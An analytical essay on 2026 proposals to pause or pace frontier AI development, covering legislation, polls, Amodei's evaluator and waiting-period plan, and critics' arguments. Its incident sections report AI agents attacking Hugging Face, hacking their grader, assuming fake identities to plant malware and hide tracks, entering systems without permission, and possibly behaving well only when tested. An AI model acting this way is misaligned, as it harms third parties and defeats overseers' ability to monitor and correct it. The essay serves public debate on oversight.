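The Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Aguirre, who runs the institute, had published his own, more detailed plan that March. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a pause with a ban. Two months later Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for an indefinite pause.

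| Proposal | Trigger | Scope | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories, with a government moratorium if they don't act quickly | A date at least six months away |
| 2025 Statement | Developing superintelligence | Everyone; other AI carries on | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Aguirre | Passing a cap on computing power, for training or for running a model | AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence; tools carry on | A decision by "humanity as a whole", once science and government are ready |
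| Sanders–Casar pause | Training with 10²⁵ operations or more | Developers in the United States | A new department that has its staff and its safety rules |
| Sanders–Casar ban | AI that exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | The same, while the government seeks treaties with other countries | Nothing, unless Congress repeals it |
| Hendrycks | The biggest training runs | Frontier developers; narrow models exempt | No date or condition |

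The 2023 letter's signatories asked whether we should build minds that might replace us, but they wanted experts to spend a six-month pause writing safety protocols while developers helped policymakers set up regulators. None of this would have revealed whether the public wanted such minds. The Future of Life Institute also stressed in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wasn't asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale.

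No leading laboratory stopped. The signatories had cited human cloning and the genetic modification of embryos as technologies that society had paused before. Those are real precedents, but neither technology had an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars behind it.

The 2025 Statement, which has 134,015 signatures, fits the consent argument much better because it makes public agreement a separate condition. Even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would remain until the public wanted superintelligence. The Statement doesn't say how anyone would measure "strong public buy-in", or whether the public is American or global. Its supporters don't quite agree on what they signed. Hardin calls it a prohibition, while Stuart Russell, a signatory and a leading AI researcher, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for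 adequate safety measures, which leaves almost no role for public agreement.

Unusually, Aguirre wants to cap the computing power that companies use to run models as well as to train them. A trained model can do far more if its owner runs it faster or on more chips, so a rule about training alone would miss some of the danger. He would enforce the caps partly through the chips themselves, which only a few companies make. He would also make developers of the most dangerous systems pay for any harm, however careful they had been, and exempt developers of more limited systems from that rule, giving companies a financial reason to build tools.

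### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill has the most detail. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would take almost four months to do 10²⁵. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twice the threshold, so the bill would start at roughly the same size of model as the 2023 letter, even though frontier models have advanced a lot since then.

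Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that wasn't already out. As The Standard describes it, this might stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety problem, which is the kind of work Hendrycks wants companies to do during a pause.

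Deciding what to ban permanently was hard. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. That would also have banned AGI, as most people use the term. The version they introduced three weeks later defined it as AI that exceeds people across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This still leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert in each field. Today's models might already be banned if it is with an average person, but could be years from meeting the definition if it is with the best experts.

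The bill also bans systems with what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Researchers have already observed models deceiving people in tests, so this clause could affect companies long before anyone builds a superintelligence, depending on how the department interprets it.

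People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. The department could also order a dangerous system off the internet or make a company disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

The bill is an odd way to let society decide. Its pause ends when an agency has hired staff and written rules, whether or not the public has deliberated. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving the agency's posts empty, and one who liked it could fill them with industry allies. The ban also settles the question about superintelligence instead of leaving it open. The bill's sponsors could fairly reply that democracies decide by passing laws, and that a later Congress could repeal this one.

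As of December 2026, the House bill, H.R. 10538, and the Senate bill, S. 5493, are still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports on a speech in which Sanders said he plans to reintroduce the legislation when the new Congress meets. He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said Congress should act on their warnings anyway.

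Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI wants a deal between America and China to end the race, but it declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

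Hendrycks's proposal is simpler. Constantin reports that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but after companies spent years blocking them, he now wants "a more blunt intervention". Laboratories would stop their biggest training runs but could keep selling access to existing models, so they would still have income. He would exempt narrow models, including those that generate voices. He gave no condition for ending the pause, so it is hard to tell whether he wants to allow time for safety work, give the public time to decide, or prevent more powerful models altogether.

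### How the wording of polls changes the result

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center polled American adults on the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, 27% thought it was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The poll doesn't show that a majority wants a pause, because some people who think AI is developing too fast may only want it to slow down.

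CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, let Americans distinguish between slowing AI down and stopping it, and they wanted to slow it but not stop it.

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the 2025 Statement in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. It is hard to disagree with this, since the alternative sounds like building something unsafe. People might answer very differently if they were asked about delaying superintelligence for twenty years, with no mention of safety.

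In the same poll, 73% wanted robust regulation and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because the other 95% would include anyone who has no opinion or who wants America to race ahead under a few sensible rules.

AP-NORC also asked what the government should treat as important. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could call every goal important, so their answers reveal little about what they would give up. But the order is still informative, because competition with China, the argument politicians use most often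 against slowing down, came last.

Researchers are more divided than the public. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down, close to the 35% in Grace's much larger survey of 2023. The similarity is weak evidence that three years of rapid progress changed few minds, because the two surveys asked different questions and, with only 103 people, chance alone could move the newer figure by about nine points either way. Almost half of the 103 also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, a view compatible with wanting to slow down.

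### What the November votes can show

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Hendrycks said the results showed how strongly voters feel about AI. After the election, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda from the first day.

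Calling the election a vote for any of these would be a stretch. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted before the election that voters distrusted AI but didn't rank it high among the issues that would decide their votes. Someone who voted for a Democrat because of grocery prices has not expressed a view about superintelligence. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party would handle it better.

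The industry's political spending is better evidence of how voters feel. The two biggest networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to an analysis by the Intercept that HR NEWS cites. They cut back sharply once it was clear how the public felt about AI and data centres, and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. People who spend money to win elections have good reason to judge public opinion correctly. But they learned that voters disliked the technology, not what voters would do about it.

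Many Americans also voted on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local measures, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so their votes don't necessarily show what they think of AI itself. Someone could oppose a data centre next to her house but be happy for the company to build it in another state, and someone who welcomes the jobs could still fear superintelligence.

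These votes show that people will restrict AI when they can vote directly on a part of it that affects them. That is some evidence against the idea that the public has consented to AI development as a whole by using its products. But no ballot included the question of whether anyone should build superintelligence, and the about 96% of the world's people who live outside the United States had no vote.

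## The case for building more slowly without stopping

Sanders and Hendrycks would halt the training of stronger models and work out later when to restart it. The heads of several frontier laboratories want to keep training them, but more slowly. Amodei made the fullest argument for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support.

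### What changed after 2023

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models could barely act as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Researchers who wanted to know why models deceive their users had very little to study. By 2026 models did all of these things, sometimes without being asked.

Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies needed more time to study AI systems. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building AI. Second, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, behaving like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificing themselves so that the group could succeed. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked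 computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how the co-founder would use "an extra year or two". Companies would work on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They would also test models for longer and aim for "operational excellence", which seems to mean running training and security without careless mistakes.

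The value of an extra year or two depends on how close this research is to succeeding. Suppose dangerous models are two years away and researchers need three years to learn how to control them. One extra year would then give them enough time. If they need twenty years, it would barely help, and someone who believed that would have a better reason to support Hendrycks. Amodei is betting on something like the shorter figure, though nobody knows which is right.

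### Evaluators, democracies and China

Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. A team from outside the company would get ongoing access like an employee's and would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

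Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to give them a waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He thinks companies should start setting standards voluntarily, since laws take time to pass.

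Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. The level just below a full pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. He would also keep advanced chips from China, so he wants America both to slow down and to stay ahead.

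The full pause at the top of this ladder is odd, because Amodei called pausing "undesirable" two months later. He may have mainly meant a pause that leaves China out, but he also cited AI's benefits, which would be a reason against a worldwide pause too.

### Five principles for a law

In his November sequel, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. In outline, they would require:

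1. Companies to assess the risks before each frontier training run, and independent auditors to check the assessments.
2. A government agency or licensed outsiders to test models, with the power to block a release.
3. Every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
5. A government agency to set capability thresholds and block any model that crosses one without matching safeguards.

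The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei calls fully autonomous self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is "not there yet".

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would let people harmed by a careless AI company sue it even if it had complied with the law.

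### What each delay would slow

Anthropic has already adopted some of these measures, including three delays.

| Delay | What waits | What continues | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next flagship | The start of pre-training | Smaller research and sales of existing models | At least six weeks, longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied |
| Anthropic's research rule | Using a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Alignment, security and other safety work | 14 days |
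| Anthropic's release hold | General release of new frontier models | Training and research | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |
| Amodei's proposed law | Using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, at every frontier company | Safety work, training and sales | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |

Delaying pre-training pushes back everything that depends on the new model, but it doesn't slow the improvement of models Anthropic has already pre-trained. The 14-day rule currently slows development even less. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, but during the two weeks staff can presumably use the previous version, so they lose only the new version's improvements over it.

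The longer wait would do much more if AI ever learned to build its successor alone. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. If building a model takes *b* days and the model must wait *w* days before building the next one, there can be at most 365 / (*b* + *w*) generations in a year. If building took a week, there could be 52 generations a year with no wait, about 17 with a 14-day wait, and four or five with a wait of 60 to 90 days. But if building took six months, a 60-day wait would only reduce the number from two to one and a half, and might reduce it by less, since staff could start on the next model with the help of an old one.

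The rule would restrict companies fairly little now and a great deal in the situation Amodei fears, which is a sensible way to design a speed limit. But it wouldn't limit how much each generation could improve on the last, so a company could still make one enormous jump.

It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic is keeping its own rules. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pre-training or will see the day it starts. Amodei doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work, and it isn't always clear how that differs from work that makes a model more capable. A researcher who finds out why a model makes mistakes in long proofs has made it easier to monitor, and probably also easier to improve.

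### Whether anyone can measure the pace

"Pacing" can mean almost anything unless someone names a speed. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". None of the rival chief executives who endorsed the September essay proposed a rate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Dianne Penn, a head of product there, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing". That is accurate, but a release couldn't have broken the promise because nobody had set a speed limit.

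The November proposals partly answer this objection, because anyone with the right access can check whether 60 days have passed. But someone still has to decide which models are "much more capable" than the last, which again requires measuring how capable frontier models are.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, the same average that Binz and colleagues used to score Centaur. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity keeps falling as models improve, whereas an exam score can't rise any further once a model answers every question correctly.

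Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own private code, so nobody else can check them. Perplexity alone can't show how far a model exceeds people, because language models overtook people at guessing the next word years ago but still make mistakes that a child wouldn't. It might still become a useful measure of the speed of progress if laboratories agreed on a shared secret text and let evaluators run the test. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure.

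### The employees, Hassabis and OpenAI

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked only for the ability to slow down later, so even an employee who opposed slowing down at the time could sign. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, and several people from OpenAI. Two months later, Amodei wanted to use the option to slow down.

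Two weeks before the letter, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* had proposed an institution that could coordinate a slowdown. It would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, a developer whose model passed a set of benchmarks would become a "frontier lab" and share new models with the body 30 days before release. The body would test whether these models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether users or the models themselves could get around the safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

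All this applies only to release, so a company could keep training stronger models during the tests. The power to slow training is separate, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown "if dangers mount".

In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI asked for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI would rely on standards shared among companies, whereas Amodei wants a law. Diario TI notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

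Most of these measures are about safety. A company could pass every risk assessment, wait out every 90-day period and satisfy every tester, and still build the machines that de Garis's Cosmists want. Hassabis says that society as a whole should discuss human purpose and the economics of a world without scarcity, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. But the standards body he proposes would test models for dangers such as hacking, and wouldn't organise that discussion.

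OpenAI's limit on superintelligence is different because it would apply even to perfectly aligned AI. Suppose a machine governed a country so wisely that everyone was healthy and content, but nobody could understand its reasons or overrule it. It might pass any test of alignment, but OpenAI would still object because it wants people to keep control of their own future. That is a preference about what kind of future to have, and Shiller or Sutton could disagree with it while being just as careful about safety. OpenAI leaves society to decide how large the limit should be, but it has already made part of that decision by ruling out a future in which people give up control.

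### What the evaluators have seen

The best example of access so far is METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR started on 12 August, according to Tech Trenches, a month before Amodei made his commitment. METR found it very hard to interpret what the staff told it, and Anthropic's redactions left readers of the report with much less information. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

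That still seems to be less than he promised. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee. He calls the commitment excellent but says it has proved hard and annoying to keep, because even a company with nothing shameful to hide has trade secrets. Evaluators who must request each document have to know what to ask for, whereas an employee can look at something just because it seems odd.

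Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators could be independent even with full access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors to be there, and the threat of large fines gives them power. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He thinks an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one, and an evaluator whom the industry paid equally well would hardly be independent. He expects the evaluators to be less like bank supervisors than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

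Amodei's November essay addresses part of this. He now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators, and he agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A law would stop a company from removing evaluators who embarrassed it. It would solve the problem of pay only if the evaluators worked for someone else, as bank examiners do. Their employer could be an agency that charged every frontier company a fee.

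### Who gains from the rules

Amodei made both appeals around the time Anthropic sold shares to the public. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, since the government would make everyone adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic can now easily afford government testing and a resident evaluator, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for them with much less money.

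Hassabis and Amodei reply that their rules would cover only frontier developers, and Business Standard reports that Hassabis would exempt start-up and university models that stay below the frontier. This would protect small firms that stay behind but not one that is about to catch up, which is the firm an established company would most like to slow down.

The waiting period, though, would be a strange rule for a leader to invent for its own advantage. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a lead. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, the leader waits while its rivals catch up. Anthropic had the top-ranked model in November, so the rule would have set it back more than most. But the critics seem to be right that the fixed costs of testing favor a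 rich company.

Some people online accused Anthropic of missing its training schedule and then calling the delay restraint. But Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors. Even Tech Trenches, which is scathing about the timing, accepts that the schedule really did change, because a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus.

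The best evidence for the critics is a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October. Tech Trenches reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and it would have needed to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on AI, including parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. Two days after the leak, someone on Anthropic's policy team said the company would revise the language on state rules, and by the end of November Amodei wanted states to be free to go further. Criticism may have changed the company's mind, or the company may ask for more in public than in private. The text of the next bill it supports should show which explanation is right.

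The New Indian Express offers a partial defence. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies don't usually control a government that is punishing them. But the Pentagon wouldn't necessarily be the regulator, and a company on bad terms with one department can still influence another. Either way, Amodei's financial interests don't affect whether a 60-day wait makes AI safer, though they are a good reason to let someone else write the details.

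### Whether leading helps

Amodei admits that being in front speeds everyone up, but he says in a footnote that his "race to the top" strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to drop back, because it might be able to improve the industry's standards from second place while pushing the frontier forward less.

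Amodei answers that the leading developer has more influence in raising other developers' standards. Anthropic has also held back at times. It withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and he thinks it probably lost much of its lead of several months as a result.

The autumn of 2026 was a fair test of whether rivals copy good practices. OpenAI matched the commitment to embedded evaluators almost at once, and in September the White House and six technology companies signed an accord that recommended similar steps. This is evidence for Amodei's view. But Hassabis endorsed pacing too, and Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", but it was dealing with misbehaviour by its own agents and may have paused without Anthropic's example. So far,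 practices seem to spread most easily when they don't slow anybody down.

### Whether care is enough

Building slowly makes sense only if builders can eventually make the technology safe. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully companies train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that with the right choices, companies can make the risks "very small".

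Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this last part without arguing for it. Careful choices can make AI less dangerous, but this doesn't show how low the danger can go. A careful climber is safer than a careless one on any mountain, but on some mountains most careful climbers still die. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but he doubts that the same approach, done well and with moderate caution, would be enough for superintelligence.

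Even today's record is mixed. Freedom Bunker reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. Anthropic's prospectus also disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems without permission during security tests. Amodei can fairly reply that this is why companies need more time, but that means his confidence rests on research nobody has done yet.

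Mowshowitz also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that nobody could build AI safely, or why it would then keep Amodei's promise to stop. A company could make such a promise far more credible by saying in advance which test results would make it stop and letting someone it doesn't pay run the tests.

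## The case against slowing down

Mowshowitz fears that pacing would do too little. Other critics agree with each other much more about policy than about AI. They think pacing already goes too far, because AI will do so much good or because a government strong enough to hold it back would itself be dangerous.

### Three reasons to press on

In his 2023 essay *AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, who created the first widely used web browser and co-founded a venture capital firm, calls AI quite possibly the best thing people have ever created. He predicts shared wealth and enormous productivity, according to Shin (2023), and wants open markets rather than regulators to shape the technology. Someone who expects these benefits will see every month of delay as a loss. In a manifesto published in October 2023, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023).

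Andreessen regards calls for a pause as a moral panic. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he divides supporters of a pause into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the Baptists who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and the bootleggers who got rich from Prohibition. Andreessen invests in technology companies, so he has a financial interest in the debate himself, which by his own reasoning is a reason to be wary of him.

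Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electric power barely affected productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers first. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will also take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

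Some opponents of slowing down worry about mass surveillance, lost jobs and growing inequality, which come from people using AI for their own ends. They argue that putting AI under central control could make those problems worse.

Max Hodak warns that a ban on AI training would require a surveillance state. His argument doesn't depend on how good AI is or how fast it spreads, so someone quite frightened of AI could agree with him.

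These views are hard to hold all at once. If AI takes decades to spread through the economy, a two-year halt in training stronger models would do fairly little harm, since hospitals and factories would still be learning to use the models they had. A short delay would lead to many deaths only if AI were about to change the world quickly, in which case people would have less time to adjust to it.

### Finding problems by use

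Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly "predicting" what a doctor already knew. Its makers hadn't noticed this.

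Cases like this support an argument against stopping:

1. Nobody can foresee every way in which a complicated system will fail.
2. People discover many of the failures only by using it.
3. Organisations try a new system on unimportant work first, and trust it with more only if it does well.
4. So most failures do little harm, and developers can fix them before the system gets more power.
5. A halt would deprive developers of these lessons.

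Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will switch it off and its makers will redesign it, long before anyone lets it run a factory. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the White House's AI plan, applies the same idea to a whole society. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he thinks of everyone as working out, in parallel, how to handle each new level of AI. A small circle of officials would know much less than all those people.

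People who want a pause can accept the first two steps. Most of them would keep existing models available, so users would still find faults, and developers would have more time to fix them before the next model. But they doubt the third and fourth steps, because a system that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in unimportant jobs and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that models have shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem that AI can help solve by detecting deception in other AI.

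People also learn little from experience when they can't trace a harm to its cause. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually find out why, but researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example themselves and expect some uses of AI to resemble social media more than cars.

### What the incidents of 2026 showed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had trusted them with real work. The break-in hurt another company, though failures in tests are supposed to be harmless. LawAI, which studies AI law, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks that summer. In one British test, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, an Anthropic model assumed a fake identity, tried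 to persuade a person to put malware into open-source software, and hid its tracks when that failed.

Opponents of slowing down can still find some support in this attack. Safety researchers had warned for years that agents might cheat on their tests, but nobody had predicted this attack, and companies learned a lot from it. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, Greg Brockman said that OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August. OpenAI has also brought in outside evaluators from METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

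It's much less clear that the fixes worked. OpenAI's agents were still misbehaving in September, when the company paused training of its most capable models. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems, which the company disputes. Huo (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that AI researchers told NPR companies were racing to make their systems more capable and autonomous while safety fell behind.

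Other industries often stop while they learn from a failure. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months while Boeing looked for a solution. OpenAI also slowed down when it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. The incidents therefore support learning by use only when people can recover from the failures, and they don't show that companies can learn fast enough while building at full speed.

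### Whether safety research needs stronger models

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argues that a pause would damage the alignment research it is meant to help. Researchers make progress by observing how a model behaves, changing something and observing it again. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, debated philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks this work achieved very little and spread some mistaken ideas. She expects a pause to have the same result, because researchers could experiment only on existing models and couldn't test their theories on stronger ones.

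Belrose was optimistic about what researchers could do with good models. Developers can change every number in a neural network. During training, software works out how to adjust each one to improve the model's score. Belrose argued that this would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan wouldn't help the score. She thought GPT-4 could hardly be more aligned than it already was.

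The events of 2026 support the first part of her argument better than the second. Researchers who had only GPT-4 could not have studied how hundreds of capable agents cooperate in an attack, so a pause in 2023 would have left them without important evidence. But training rewards whatever raises the score, which can include cheating that the grader doesn't notice. Training can therefore accidentally encourage the kind of behaviour OpenAI's agents showed when they tried to hack their grader.

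The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar objection in September 2026, when Sanders called for an immediate halt. He asked, "Pause to do what?", and argued that stopping could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

Constantin reports that Hendrycks wants laboratories to spend the pause making models more reliable and secure, closing the loopholes that let users get around safeguards, and helping to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. None of this requires a stronger model. Even Amodei, who opposes a general halt, accepts that researchers now have plenty to study in existing models.

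During a long pause, researchers might solve the problems in existing models and still not know whether their solutions would work on a superintelligence. But continuing development wouldn't avoid this difficulty, because somebody would still have to build the first superintelligence without having studied one. A pause would let researchers do all the useful experiments they could before anyone took that step.

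Belrose has a more practical worry about how governments would write the rules. Much alignment research also makes models more capable, so she expects officials to require approval for it, which would slow it down. The Sanders–Casar bill's freeze on modifying large models could also slow this research, unless lawmakers exempted safety work.

### Who would get the power

To enforce a halt, a government needs to know who has large numbers of AI chips and what they are doing with them. Belrose thinks a global authority powerful enough to do this everywhere would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she also considers an existential catastrophe.

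The amount of surveillance needed to enforce a ban depends on the size of the forbidden training runs. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so about 800 of them would need a year to reach the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The largest runs use far more chips, in data centres that need as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could check those buildings without reading anyone's messages.

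But chips keep getting cheaper. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continues, in ten years the same run will cost as much as 50 of those chips cost today. Many firms and universities could afford that, and inspectors would have to watch all of them. Hodak's warning therefore seems exaggerated for a two-year pause on the largest runs, but much more reasonable for a ban meant to last decades.

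Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government's powers would expand as the technology got harder to control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they recall that the American government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later officials lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who want to restrict AI to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would ban models that anyone can download or prevent researchers from moving abroad.

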